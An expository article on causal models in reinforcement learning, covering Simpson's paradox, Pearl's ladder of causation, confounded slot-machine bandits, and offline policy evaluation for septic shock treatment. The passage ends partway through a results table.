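# Causal models in reinforcement learning, algorithmic fairness and AI safety

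## What a causal model says that a probability distribution does not

A causal model describes what each variable in a system causally depends on, and by what rule. Researchers use such models to predict the effects of an action and to ask what would have happened if someone had acted differently. A probability distribution over the same variables gives only the frequency of each combination of values, so two systems that work quite differently can have the same distribution.

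Since about 2015, researchers have adopted causal models in three areas of artificial intelligence: reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error; algorithmic fairness, which studies whether automated decisions wrong the people they affect; and AI safety, which studies how to keep AI systems from causing unintended harm.

Most of this work uses the structural causal model, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed from the 1990s on. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines it as having four parts: the variables of interest, a set of background variables that stand for everything outside the model, a probability distribution over the background variables, and one function for each variable of interest. The function assigns the variable its value from its direct causes and its background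 factors, written vᵢ ← fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ). The arrow runs only from causes to effect. For example, pushing a barometer's needle does not change the air pressure that normally moves it.

A causal graph represents a causal model by drawing an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, without specifying the functions that relate them. Most of the graph's content comes from its missing arrows, because each one is a claim that one variable has no direct effect on another.

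### A treatment that looks harmful

A hypothetical hospital has 1,000 patients, half of them severe cases. Doctors treat 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. Among mild cases, 90% recover with treatment and 80% without it. Among severe cases, 50% recover with treatment and 30% without it.

| | Treated | Of whom recover | Untreated | Of whom recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |
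| Mild | 100 | 90 (90%) | 400 | 320 (80%) |
| All | 500 | 290 (58%) | 500 | 350 (70%) |

The treatment helps both kinds of patient, the mild by 10 points and the severe by 20, but someone who saw only the bottom row would stop it. Treated patients do worse overall because doctors give the treatment mostly to sicker people. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Severity is a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables correlate even if neither affects the other.

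To find out what the treatment does, one has to ask about an intervention. An intervention sets a variable from outside and so cuts it off from its usual causes; Pearl's notation for it is do(T = 1). In the structural model one deletes the function for treatment, puts the constant 1 in its place and leaves everything else alone. Write S for severity, T for treatment and R for recovery. The graph has arrows from S to T, from S to R and from T to R, so the joint distribution splits into three factors:

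P(s, t, r) = P(s) · P(t | s) · P(r | s, t)

The middle factor describes how doctors choose whom to treat. Under the intervention they no longer choose, and the factor drops out. Summing over severity then gives the adjustment formula:

P(R = 1 | do(T = t)) = Σₛ P(R = 1 | T = t, S = s) · P(S = s)

With the hospital's numbers, treating everyone yields a recovery rate of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70, and treating no one yields 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.55, so the treatment raises recovery by 15 percentage points. The misleading observed rates come from the same sums with different weights. Among the treated, 80% are severe cases, so the observed rate is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58. Among the untreated, 20% are severe, so the rate is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.70. Conditioning on treatment weights severe and mild cases by their shares among the people who got it, while intervening weights them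 by their shares in the whole hospital.

Now suppose that the numbers in the table are the same, but the drug was assigned at random and severity was recorded a day after treatment. The drug often causes complications, so the arrow now runs from treatment to severity. This makes severity a mediator, a variable through which one variable affects another. Because treatment was random, the bottom row gives the causal effect, which is that the drug cuts recovery from 0.70 to 0.58. Adjusting for severity would be a mistake, since it would hide the harm the drug does through complications. The correct medical advice is therefore the opposite of that in the first story, even though the data are the same.

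No amount of further data of the same kind would settle which story is true. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a lawn sprinkler, rain and a slippery pavement. A graph in which the slippery pavement causes the rain can fit the records perfectly well. It fails only under intervention, because it wrongly implies that drying the pavement could stop the rain.

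Identification means showing that one can compute a causal quantity from the available data and the stated assumptions. In the first story, the adjustment formula does this because ordinary hospital records supply every term on its right-hand side. But the formula works only if severity is the only common cause of treatment and recovery, and if each severity group includes both treated and untreated patients. If doctors had treated every severe case, the records could not supply the 0.3 recovery rate for untreated severe patients.

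The first condition is the most likely to fail. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes experienced doctors who prescribe aggressive treatment when they sense something badly wrong that is not recorded in the chart. This is a real concern with hospital records on septic shock. Other methods can sometimes deal with an unrecorded confounder. The front-door adjustment, for instance, does so by using a suitable mediator. Pearl's do-calculus is a set of rules for rewriting expressions that contain "do" into expressions without it, where the graph allows this. A randomised trial avoids the problem by assigning treatment at random, which removes the arrow into treatment.

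### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts questions about a system into three levels: seeing, doing and imagining. Questions about seeing concern what an observation reveals about something else, such as how likely a patient is to recover given that they got the drug. Questions about doing concern what an action would bring about. Questions about imagining concern what would have happened in a past case had some variable been different, such as whether a patient's headache would still have gone away if they had not taken aspirin. An answer to this third kind of question is called a counterfactual.

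Bareinboim and colleagues describe an invented drug that looks very different at each of the three levels. The drug saves patients who have a natural resistance to a disease and kills those who don't. Doctors cannot see resistance, but they prescribe mostly to patients with high blood pressure, which in this model only resistant patients have. The drug looks excellent at the first level, where 74% of those who take it survive, against 32% of those who don't. At the second level, giving it to everyone would leave 25% alive, and giving it to no one would leave 40%. At the third level, only about 2% of the people who went without the drug and died would have lived had they taken it, while roughly 89% of those who went without it and lived would have died on it. The doctors were choosing well, since 44% of all patients survive under their practice, more than under either blanket policy.

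Computing a counterfactual from a structural causal model takes three steps, which Pearl calls abduction, action and prediction. Abduction uses what happened to update the probabilities of the background factors. Action makes the intervention by replacing the function of the chosen variable with a constant. Prediction then runs the altered model forward with the updated probabilities.

We can use these steps to work out whether a severe case in the first hospital, who was treated and did not recover, would have recovered without treatment. The steps need functions, which the table does not give. Suppose a background factor U, spread evenly between 0 and 1, stands for her unrecorded frailty. A treated severe case recovers when U is below 0.5 and an untreated one when U is below 0.3, which reproduces the rates in the table. In the abduction step, we infer that U is at least 0.5, because she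 was treated and did not recover. In the action step, we set treatment to zero. In the prediction step, we find that she would recover only if U were below 0.3, which is impossible, so her probability of recovery without treatment is 0.

If we change one function so that an untreated severe case recovers when U is above 0.7, the recovery rate without treatment is still 30%, so no trial would detect the difference. But given that U is at least 0.5, the chance that it exceeds 0.7, and that she would therefore have recovered without treatment, is now 0.3 / 0.5, or 60%. Depending on how the hidden factor works, the treatment either had nothing to do with her failure to recover or more likely than not caused it. The experimental rates are consistent with any probability from 0 to 0.6 that she would have recovered without treatment.

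Two causal models can predict the same experimental results and still imply opposite answers about what would have happened to a particular person. Suppose a treatment X is 0 or 1. In the first model, the outcome Y is a fair coin flip, coded 0 or 1 and unaffected by X. In the second, Y is X XOR a fair coin flip, so Y is 1 exactly when X and the coin differ. In both models, Y is 1 half the time whichever value X is set to, so an experimenter would correctly conclude that X has no effect on average. But the models disagree about someone with X = 1 and Y = 0. In the first model, the coin was 0, and Y would still have been 0 if X had been 0. In the second, the coin must have been 1, so Y would have been 1 if X had been 0. Bareinboim and colleagues use a nearly identical pair of models for a patient who took a treatment and died. Without the treatment, the patient would still have died in one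 model but survived in the other.

The causal hierarchy theorem states that for almost every structural causal model, the facts at one level leave some facts at the next level open. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over the possible models has zero probability of being an exception. There are no exceptions from seeing to doing, because for any model one can build another with the same observed frequencies but different effects of some intervention. A few exceptions exist from doing to imagining. For example, if Y copies X, experiments determine every counterfactual because no hidden factor affects how Y responds to X. The proof for the typical case takes two settings of the background factors that lead to different responses and swaps those responses with a small probability, in a way that keeps every experimental result the same but changes some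 counterfactual.

Causal conclusions are still possible under the theorem, but they require assumptions, and a causal graph is one convenient way to state them. Some higher-level questions can still be partly answered, since even a range from 0 to 0.6 is informative. A set of models with probability zero may also include systems that people care about, because engineers deliberately build near-deterministic devices.

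*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) proves that any assumption strong enough to let experiments settle counterfactuals in general cannot itself be verified statistically. For example, assuming that the treatment never hurts anybody would put the severe patient's figure at 0. Trials could refute that assumption but never confirm it.

### Reinforcement learning and the second level

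In reinforcement learning, an agent, usually a computer program, observes the state of its environment, takes an action, and then receives a numerical reward and observes the new state. It repeats this many times and adjusts its policy, the rule that maps observations to actions, to collect as much reward as possible in the long run. The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) defines it by its states and actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, a reward function, the probabilities of the starting states and a discount factor. The discount factor makes later rewards count for less. With a factor of 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its full value.

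An agent that tries actions for itself is performing interventions, so its experience belongs to the second level without any causal theory. Reinforcement learning still needs causal models, partly because many agents do not get to act. In offline reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy from records of someone else's decisions, and off-policy evaluation estimates how well a policy would do from data collected under another policy. Such records are first-level data. The standard setting assumes that the recorded state contains everything that influenced both the decision and the result. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues drop that assumption by adding a hidden variable that can affect the action, the reward and the next state. The observed reward of an action can then differ from its actual effect, as it did in the hospital example.

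### What the models are supposed to buy

Advocates of causal models cite several advantages, two of which the hospital example illustrates. First, a causal model predicts the effects of actions, including untried ones. Deng and colleagues explain that a statistical model specifies one distribution, while a causal model specifies a family of distributions, one for each possible intervention. Second, a causal model distinguishes between mechanisms that yield the same data, as with the confounder and the mediator, provided that somebody knows enough about the system to draw the arrows.

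Third, a causal model can explain single cases. Lawyers and doctors want to know whether this exposure caused this illness, which population averages do not show. Pearl's probability of necessity is one way to formalize the question. It is the probability that a person who was exposed and fell ill would have stayed well without the exposure. Questions about blame and unfair treatment often have the same form.

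Another hope is that causal models stay valid when conditions change. Suppose a second hospital has the same mix of patients, but its doctors withhold the treatment from most severe cases, treating 20% of them and 80% of mild cases. The recovery rates are now 82% among the treated and 40% among the untreated. A program trained on the first hospital's data would predict worse recovery among treated patients, whose recovery rate there was 12 points lower than that of untreated patients. At the second hospital it is 42 points higher. The causal effect is 15 points in both places. If a third hospital had 80% severe cases, reweighting the same four recovery rates would give an effect of 18 points. The function that produces recovery stays the same across hospitals, and machine learning researchers who want systems to work outside their training conditions find this the most attractive item on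 the list.

It is also the one that relies most on an assumption. The four recovery rates carry over only if the treatment works the same way in the new place, and the original data contain no evidence on that. It can also be unclear what counts as an intervention. An order to treat everybody might overload the nurses and lower recovery that way, in which case the order was never a clean do(T = 1). That sounds like a reasonable explanation for a failed prediction, but the same kind of explanation can be used to excuse any failure. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) examines a natural-looking rule for matching real actions to interventions in a model, and proves that under this rule an action matches an intervention exactly when its results agree with the model's prediction. No experiment could then show the model to be wrong, so users have to decide beforehand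 which actions they will accept as tests.

### The case for doing without

The statistician Philip Dawid argued in 2000 for causal inference without counterfactuals, and Bareinboim and colleagues cite him as an example of scepticism about the third level. He objected that nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated at the same moment, so any claim about how the two outcomes are related in one person depends on something that data cannot show. The XOR pair shows how much can depend on this unobservable relationship. Dawid instead treats causal inference as an aid to decisions. Someone choosing a treatment for the next patient needs the distribution of outcomes under each option, which is a second-level quantity. Two models that agree on all of these distributions recommend the same choice, so for Dawid their remaining disagreement does not matter.

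Pearl's side replies that if functions and background factors determine what a system does, whether or not anyone knows them, then every counterfactual about it has a definite value. Dawid would presumably reject that premise, since the dispute is about whether hidden factors fix each patient's response in advance.

Dawid seems to be right that choosing actions from known effects doesn't require counterfactuals. But a court deciding whether a drug killed someone has to answer a counterfactual question. The defensible answer is often a range, or a single figure with the extra assumption stated alongside it.

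Another line of criticism accepts all the causal questions as legitimate but denies that they need a special language. Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner (2025), in *Position*, hold that ordinary probability is sufficient. In their running example, people with headaches choose their own dose of aspirin. Those with worse headaches take more, so longer headaches go with higher doses even if aspirin does nothing. To find the effect of assigning a dose, Mlodozeniec and colleagues write down one joint distribution over the observed world and a second world in which somebody else sets the dose. The two worlds share the parameters that govern how severity and dose determine the length of a headache, but in the second the dose no longer depends on severity. Conditioning on the data then gives the right answer without Pearl's "do" operator. The three researchers regard Pearl's notation as a useful shorthand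 for such a joint model.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues handle counterfactuals in the same way, by letting the actual and imagined worlds share facts about one individual. This exposes a weakness in the standard definition, under which a structural causal model carries all background factors over from the actual case to the imagined one. Suppose part of the randomness is in how much active substance a tablet contains. If the friend with the headache had taken a different tablet, there is no reason to think it would have had the same manufacturing error. Which factors to hold fixed depends on the question, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues can choose them, while the standard definition always fixes them all.

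In a 2025 talk at the University of Pittsburgh, *A Bayesian Reduction of Causation in Causal Models*, Mohseni disputed that the hierarchy theorem shows causal claims to be irreducible to probabilistic ones, and presented a general reduction of claims about interventions within structural causal models. The talk also offered a representation theorem in the style of Bruno de Finetti, who showed that a person who thinks the order of a series of observations is irrelevant must reason as if a fixed but unknown chance produced them. *Is Causal Reasoning Harder than Probabilistic Reasoning?* (2021), a computer science paper, also supports some kind of translation. It gives an efficient procedure for turning the question of whether a set of causal statements is consistent into the same question about purely probabilistic statements.

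This conflicts with the theorem less than the rhetoric on either side suggests. The theorem concerns the distribution of the observed variables, while the two-world model is a distribution over more than those. Its halves are linked by the premise that headaches respond to aspirin in the same way whoever picks the dose, which is a causal assumption written in probabilistic terms. Mlodozeniec and colleagues acknowledge that substantial assumptions are necessary and regard the dispute as mostly semantic. Whether causation is ultimately anything more than probability remains an open question in philosophy, but the choice of notation does not change what one can conclude from a given set of records. The hospital's table fits both stories, so someone has to specify the causal direction.

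### How the three fields took them up

The ideas behind causal models are old. Jerzy Neyman wrote about potential outcomes in 1923, and Donald Rubin developed the idea from 1974 on. From 1943 on, economists represented interventions as changes to a system of equations, and by 1960 Robert Strotz and Herman Wold wrote of "wiping out" an equation. Pearl combined this treatment of interventions with graphs in a 1995 paper and a 2000 book.

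Reinforcement learning researchers began using causal models in the mid-2010s. The examples of this work listed in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) start in 2015, include learning from confounded records by 2018 and imitating experts by 2019, and become more numerous after that. In fairness research, the definition that drew the most attention, counterfactual fairness, dates from 2017. Around 2019, AI safety researchers began to analyse the incentives of AI systems with causal influence diagrams, which descend from diagrams that decision analysts were using in the 1980s.

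According to the general surveys that followed, progress is hard to measure. Kaddour and colleagues observe that assumptions differ between methods and that many can't be tested with the available data. Deng and colleagues list building benchmarks as part of the remaining work.

Eleven test environments published by da Costa Cunha and colleagues in 2025 give an idea of the scale at which researchers test such methods. Three are variants of CartPole, where a program balances a pole on a moving cart. Others are slot-machine problems, a walk across a small frozen lake, blackjack, and simulated choices of a dose, a price or a target for advertising. All eleven are simulations, and their designers built the causal difficulty into each. One of the accompanying algorithms eliminated between 99.8% and 100% of the performance loss caused by misleading features, but it was designed to ignore those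 features. Another earned 65% more reward than its baseline when a hidden variable distorted the data. Such results are good evidence that a method works as its mathematics predicts when its assumptions hold. Those assumptions are not guaranteed to hold in a hospital or on a road, and da Costa Cunha and colleagues write that reinforcement learning of any kind is not yet widely applicable in real production systems.

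## Slot machines that react to the gambler: when trial and error is not enough

A program that learns by trial and error is already running experiments, so it ought to have little need for a causal model. The multi-armed bandit problem is the simplest test of this. A player faces several slot machines, or arms, each with an unknown chance of paying out, and picks one per round. Playing the machine that looks best so far earns money now, while trying another gives the player information that may lead to higher winnings later. Researchers score a strategy by its regret, which is how much less it wins than it would by always making the best choice. A good strategy's regret per round shrinks towards zero as the player gathers evidence.

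Thompson sampling, proposed in 1933, is a standard strategy. It keeps a tally of wins and losses for each arm and uses it to compute a probability distribution over that arm's true payout rate. In each round it draws one rate at random from each distribution and plays the arm with the highest draw. An arm with few plays has a wide distribution, so the strategy still plays it occasionally.

### The greedy casino

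*Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) describes an imaginary casino where Thompson sampling and similar algorithms fail. The casino has two machines, M1 and M2, and a light that sometimes blinks. Its owners have found that sober gamblers tend to choose M1 when the light is off and M2 when it blinks, and that drunk gamblers do the reverse. The gamblers don't know this. The owners fit the machines with sensors that detect drunkenness and set the payout rates as follows.

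| Gambler | Light | Natural choice | M1 pays | M2 pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | Off | M1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober | Blinking | M2 | 50% | 10% |
| Drunk | Off | M2 | 40% | 20% |
| Drunk | Blinking | M1 | 20% | 40% |

Each row occurs a quarter of the time. Gamblers who follow their inclination win 10%, 10%, 20% and 20% of the time in the four rows, or 15% on average. The law requires 30%, so the state sends inspectors, who recruit players from the floor and assign each to a machine at random. M1 then pays (10 + 50 + 40 + 20) / 4 = 30%, M2 pays the same, and the casino passes. A gambler who always went against their inclination would win 45% of the time.

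In the notation of the previous section, P(win | M1) is 0.15 and P(win | do(M1)) is 0.30. The two differ because drunkenness and the light are confounders. The 2026 monograph on causal reinforcement learning by Bareinboim and colleagues reuses the casino example, but one sentence gives the payout of a fixed machine as 0.15. The correct figure is 0.30, as in the monograph's own table and the 2015 paper. Gamblers who go against their inclination therefore win three times as often as those who follow it, but only one and a half times as often as those who always play the same machine.

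The 2015 team ran four standard bandit algorithms in this casino, including Thompson sampling, and none picked the better machine more often than a coin flip would. More data could not have helped, because a standard algorithm chooses from the record of past rounds, which is unrelated to whether the current gambler is drunk or the light is blinking. Whichever machine it chooses, it wins 30% of the time on average, so its estimates for the two machines converge to the same number.

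### Conditioning on the intention

The standard rule picks the action a with the highest E[Y | do(X = a)], where Y is the reward. Bareinboim and colleagues replace it with a rule that takes account of the action x that the player was about to choose:

choose the a that maximises E[Y_{X=a} | X = x]

The expression stands for the expected reward if the player had done a, given that they were inclined to do x. A gambler inclined towards M1 is either sober with the light off or drunk with it blinking. Across those two cases, M1 pays 15% on average and M2 pays 45%, so the gambler should switch to M2. Likewise, a gambler inclined towards M2 should switch to M1. Someone who could see both the drunkenness and the light would do no better than 45%, because in every row the better machine is the one the gambler did not want.

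One way to learn these rates is to stop players just before they act, write down what they were going to do, and then assign a machine at random. With only two machines, arithmetic will do instead. The 30% that M2 pays under random assignment is an average over people who wanted M2 and people who wanted M1, half the players each. Writing q for M2's payout among those who wanted M1:

0.30 = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × q

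This gives q = 0.45. A statistician with the inspectors' figures and an afternoon of watching the floor could work out that gamblers should switch machines, without asking them what they intended. With three machines, each such equation has two unknowns, so someone has to interrupt gamblers and ask which machine they intended to play.

Sometimes the rule favours following the original intention, as it does with the invented drug of the previous section, which doctors prescribe mostly to the patients it saves. Of the treated patients, 74% survived, and the same arithmetic shows that about 60% would have survived without the drug. Of the untreated patients, 32% survived, and about 5% would have survived with it.

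The casino rule is relevant to Dawid's claim that choosing well does not require counterfactuals. The rule has the form of a counterfactual, since it concerns what M2 would have paid a gambler who was heading for M1, but an ordinary experiment can measure this. The experimenter records which machine each gambler intends to play, assigns machines at random, and looks at what M2 pays those who intended to play M1. The severe patient in the first hospital was a harder case because the question about her depended on her having failed to recover, and no trial can assign treatments after seeing their outcomes.

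The 2015 team built the rule into an algorithm, Causal Thompson Sampling, which keeps a separate tally for each pair of intended and actual machine. Before play starts, it uses the records of ordinary gamblers to fill in the tallies for playing the intended machine. In each round it notes the intended machine and compares the estimated payouts of playing it and of switching. It then draws a payout rate for each option, as Thompson sampling does, and multiplies the draw for the option with the lower estimate by 1 minus the gap between the two estimates, which is 0.7 at the casino's true rates. It plays the option with the higher result and adds the outcome to the tally for that pair.

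The simulations ran for 1,000 plays, and the results are averaged over 1,000 repetitions. The two kinds of data disagree more sharply in a second environment, "paradoxical switching". M1 looks better there when gamblers are only observed (they win 40% of the time on M1 against 15% on M2), but M2 looks slightly better in a randomised trial (37.5% against 35%). The best policy is again to go against every inclination, which wins 45% of the time.

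| Regret after 1,000 plays | Greedy casino | Paradoxical switching |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 150.47 | 83.56 |
| Thompson sampling with the intention as an extra input | 11.03 | 13.39 |
| Causal Thompson Sampling | 0.94 | 4.71 |

The first figure matches the payout table, since a player who wins 30% of the time instead of 45% wins about 150 fewer times in 1,000 plays.

### Is this just a contextual bandit?

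The middle row of that table poses a problem for the causal reading. In a contextual bandit, the player sees some information before each round, such as a patient's age, and learns which arm is best for each value of it. Standard algorithms solve this problem without causal theory. An anonymous referee who reviewed *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* for NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, objected that once the player's intention is recorded, the problem is "just" a contextual bandit. Another suggested relabelling the arms as "follow intuition" and "defy intuition", after which an ordinary algorithm would soon learn to pull the second. The three researchers largely agreed. They replied that a contextual algorithm does solve the problem if it treats intent as context, and called this the essence of their proposal.

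The simulations support the referee's view. Giving plain Thompson sampling the intention accounts for most of the improvement in the casino, from 150 to 11. The method that reached 0.94 also used the gamblers' records and the shrinking step, and the contextual version used neither. The referee thought the contextual version should do at least as well with the same records, but neither simulation tests that.

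In the 2026 monograph, Bareinboim and colleagues still argue that an intended action is unlike other context, because it drives behaviour only while the agent is left to its own inclination. If a coin flip assigns the machine, the intention has no effect on which machine is played, whereas a patient's age is the same however the treatment is chosen. This is a real difference in where the variable comes from, but it doesn't change the computation once the intention is recorded. The monograph's own algorithm runs a separate copy of a standard bandit method for each intended action, which is how one would handle any context with a few possible values.

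The causal analysis helps earlier, in deciding what to record and how to use old data. Ordinary practice is to discard the gambler's intention. But a gambler's win on M1 is evidence only about playing M1 when inclined to play M1. If an engineer gave the casino's records to a standard bandit algorithm as evidence about M1 in general, its initial estimate of M1's payout rate would be 15%, when the true rate is 30%. A difference between the observed and randomised payout rates for either machine is a sign that the intention should be recorded. If the rates agree for both machines, the equation above implies that the intention carries no information about the average payout.

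Recording the gambler's intention raises the number of payout rates to estimate for K machines from K to K². The regret bound for the monograph's algorithm grows as K√(T log T) over T rounds, about √K times the bound for a standard algorithm that doesn't track intentions. Using the records also assumes, as the first referee noticed, that the gamblers on the floor form their inclinations in the same way as the player who is getting the advice. Inclinations can also shift while a person deliberates, and the monograph counts only the final one.

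The monograph's evidence for this method is much like the toy examples the referees complained about: the same casino, and a simulated shop where following the manager's intention earns 0.1 per period and doing the opposite earns 0.9. Real intuitions are seldom so reliably wrong. The casino's gamblers are wrong because the owners studied them first and set the payouts against them.

### When an agent knows why it acts

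A program playing these machines by itself has no drunken hunches to record. Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, generalise this into an argument that an agent learning from its own actions estimates causal effects already. Rewards come after actions, so they cannot cause them. The observed reward of an action can then differ from its effect only if something unobserved influences both. But a program chooses on the basis of its own observations, perhaps with a random number added, and it has access to those observations when it learns. Nothing is left over to act as a hidden confounder. The formal version says that if the observations O include every direct cause of the action A, then

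P(Y | O, do(A = a)) = P(Y | O, A = a)

In *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning?* (2025), Schulte and Poupart call the underlying condition observation-equivalence, meaning that the policy that collected the data and the policy being learned rely on the same observations. A learner meets this condition when it learns from its own trials. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, also met it in the first phase of its training, when it learned from the games of Go masters, because the masters and the program could both see the whole board. Schulte and Poupart suggest asking whether the learner could itself carry out the policy that produced the data. Often it could not when it learns from other people's records or imitates an expert who saw more than it does, and they expect causal models to matter most in those cases.

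The running example is a footballer who shoots only when fit and close to the goal. A shot scores only if the player is fit and close and the goalkeeper is unfit. Half of all players and half of all goalkeepers are unfit. Players know whether they are fit, and learn from experience that half of the close shots they take when fit go in, whether or not someone ordered them to shoot. A coach who cannot see fitness also observes that half of all close shots go in. But if the coach orders everyone near the goal to shoot, only a quarter will score. If the coach orders only the players who were holding back to shoot, none will score, because those players are unfit.

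That last figure, like the casino's 45%, is the result of an action for someone inclined to do something else. Schulte and Poupart call this a what-if counterfactual and prove that it equals the ordinary conditional probability whenever the learner observes every common cause of the action and the outcome. The two camps therefore agree on the mathematics but disagree about whether an agent can be ignorant of the causes of its own choices, as the casino's gamblers are. Schulte and Poupart accept that people can be. They argue that a computer program's interface fixes its possible inputs, so the causes of its outputs are unlikely to be hidden from a learner with access to the program.

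For a program playing alone, this answer looks right. Its inclinations come from its own tallies and are unrelated to drink or blinking lights, so conditioning on them gains nothing, and 30% is the best it can do without new sensors. It can reach 45% only by advising a human whose inclinations reflect the drink and the lights. The human then observes more than the program does, so observation-equivalence fails even though the program is experimenting live. Schulte and Poupart's condition therefore fits the casino better than their title does. The result depends on who observed what, and learning online guarantees the right answer only if no one else's judgement is part of the decision.

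Such mixed arrangements are fairly common. A doctor using a decision aid is one example. The monograph calls such systems semi-autonomous and warns that a system that discards the human's judgement to become fully autonomous may perform worse, as both blanket policies did with the hypothetical drug.

Schulte and Poupart still see two uses for causal models, even for the lone program. The first is the hindsight counterfactual, which uses a known outcome to work out what would have happened after a different action. Suppose a fit player near the goal passes instead of shooting, and the team scores a moment later. In Schulte and Poupart's model, this can only happen if the goalkeeper is unfit, so a shot at the earlier moment would certainly have scored. Without hindsight, the shot's chance of scoring was one half. The agent can't get this answer from any conditional probability it estimates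 from experience, because the answer combines what happened after one action with the imagined result of another. The agent doesn't need such counterfactuals to choose its next move, but it can use them to turn one experience into several by adding imagined outcomes to its training data. Schulte and Poupart cite work by Sun and colleagues (2024) in which such simulated transitions sped up learning.

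### What a known graph saves

Causal models can also reduce the amount of exploration needed, and this use doesn't require hidden intentions. In an ordinary bandit, pulling one arm gives no information about the others. If the arms are interventions on variables in one causal system, their effects are connected, and a causal graph can show that some arms are not worth trying. In *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, Park and Lee (2026) list work by Lattimore and colleagues (2016) among the early demonstrations that causal information improves exploration. Park and Lee build on the structural causal bandit of Lee and Bareinboim (2018), in which the player chooses which variables to set and what values to give them.

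To see how the pruning works, suppose X affects Z and Z affects the reward Y, with no other arrows. The player can leave X and Z alone or set either or both to 0 or 1, which makes nine possible actions. Setting both has the same effect as setting Z alone, because X affects Y only through Z, so four actions can be dropped. Leaving both alone amounts to a mixture of X = 0 and X = 1, so it cannot beat the better of the two. Setting X produces a mixture of values of Z, so it cannot beat the better setting of Z. The player can therefore rule out seven actions before trying any, leaving only Z = 0 and Z = 1.

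If a hidden factor affects both Z and Y, the last step fails. Suppose Z is X XOR a coin flip, and Y is Z XOR the same flip. The coin cancels out, so Y always equals X. Setting X = 1 therefore wins every time, while setting Z to either value wins half the time. Forcing Z removes the information it carried about the coin, just as the inspectors' random assignment removed what the gamblers' choices revealed about the drink and the light. Four actions now have to stay on the list. The general method guarantees that at least one best action stays on the list in every model compatible with the graph, and we can apply it without knowing the functions or the payout rates.

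The guarantee depends on the graph being right. If the graph wrongly omits an arrow, the pruning may discard the best action before play begins, and further play cannot recover it. Park and Lee partly relax this requirement. Observational data are usually consistent with several graphs, so their search keeps every set of variables that could be the best one to intervene on in at least one of those graphs. A second extension uses data from other environments to put bounds on payouts and drops the actions that the bounds rule out. A third covers systems where an experimenter can feed different versions of an input to different mechanisms in the same individual. Park and Lee require the user to state which of these manipulations are physically possible, because a mathematically well-defined counterfactual may still be impossible to carry out. Their experiments also use models whose structure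 they specified themselves.

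## Treating septic shock: learning a policy from hospital records

Septic shock is a stage of severe infection in which blood pressure falls so low that the organs no longer get enough oxygen. It kills 30 to 40% of patients (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025, *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic*). Doctors first give norepinephrine, a drug that narrows the blood vessels, and can then add a second, vasopressin. International guidelines suggest adding vasopressin when norepinephrine is not working well enough, but they give no evidence-based norepinephrine dose at which to add it, and practice varies widely.

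Researchers would not let a program learn by trial and error on such patients, so they use offline reinforcement learning, which learns from existing hospital records. In the best-known early attempt, the AI Clinician (2018), Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues used intensive care records to learn what doses to give of intravenous fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure. They reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had given the doses the program would have chosen. Oberst and Sontag (2019) cite this work in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* and warn that evaluations based on old records are prone to confounding and small effective sample sizes.

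### Estimating a policy's results without trying it

Off-policy evaluation often works by reweighting patients. Take the hypothetical hospital from the first section, where doctors treat 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones, and suppose someone wants to know how many patients would recover if everybody got the treatment. The 400 treated severe patients have to stand in for all 500 severe patients, so each counts 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 times. The 100 treated mild patients have to stand in for 500, so each counts 1 / 0.2 = 5 times. Untreated patients count zero times, because the new policy would never have left them untreated. Among the treated, 200 severe and 90 mild patients recovered, so the estimate is

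(200 × 1.25 + 90 × 5) / 1,000 = 0.70

which is what the adjustment formula gave. When a patient's treatment involves a series of decisions, the weight is a product with one factor for each:

w = Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / b(aₜ | sₜ)

Here sₜ is the patient's recorded state at time t and aₜ is what the doctor did. The numerator is the probability that the new policy would choose aₜ in state sₜ, and the denominator is the probability that the doctors would. Weighted importance sampling, a common version, divides the weighted total by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of patients, which reduces the estimate's variance but adds some bias.

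The longer the treatment, the fewer patrecords match the new policy from start to finish. Suppose the policy prescribes one action each hour and doctors choose that action 90% of the time. After 24 hours, 8% of patients have a record that matches the policy throughout, and each counts for 12.5 patients. After 48 hours, the share of matching records falls to 0.6%, and each counts for about 157 patients.

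The weights are correct only if no unrecorded factor affects both treatment and outcome. This is Schulte and Poupart's observation-equivalence in a medical setting. If the hospital had not recorded severity, the weights would all be 2, and the estimates would be the misleading raw recovery rates, 0.58 for treating everyone and 0.70 for treating no one.

### The OVISS study

Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) applied these methods to the records of 14,453 patients already receiving norepinephrine in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, a study published in JAMA and known as OVISS. The team derived a rule from the records of 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals, then tested it on 628 others from the same hospitals and 10,217 patients from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States.

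They divided each stay into up to 120 one-hour steps. Fourteen variables, such as vital signs, laboratory results and organ support, described the patient's state in each hour. The action was to start vasopressin or not. The reward combined death in hospital with changes in blood pressure, blood lactate, norepinephrine dose and a score for organ failure. The discount factor was 0.99. The learned policy would use vasopressin far more than doctors did in the 227 other hospitals.

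| | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
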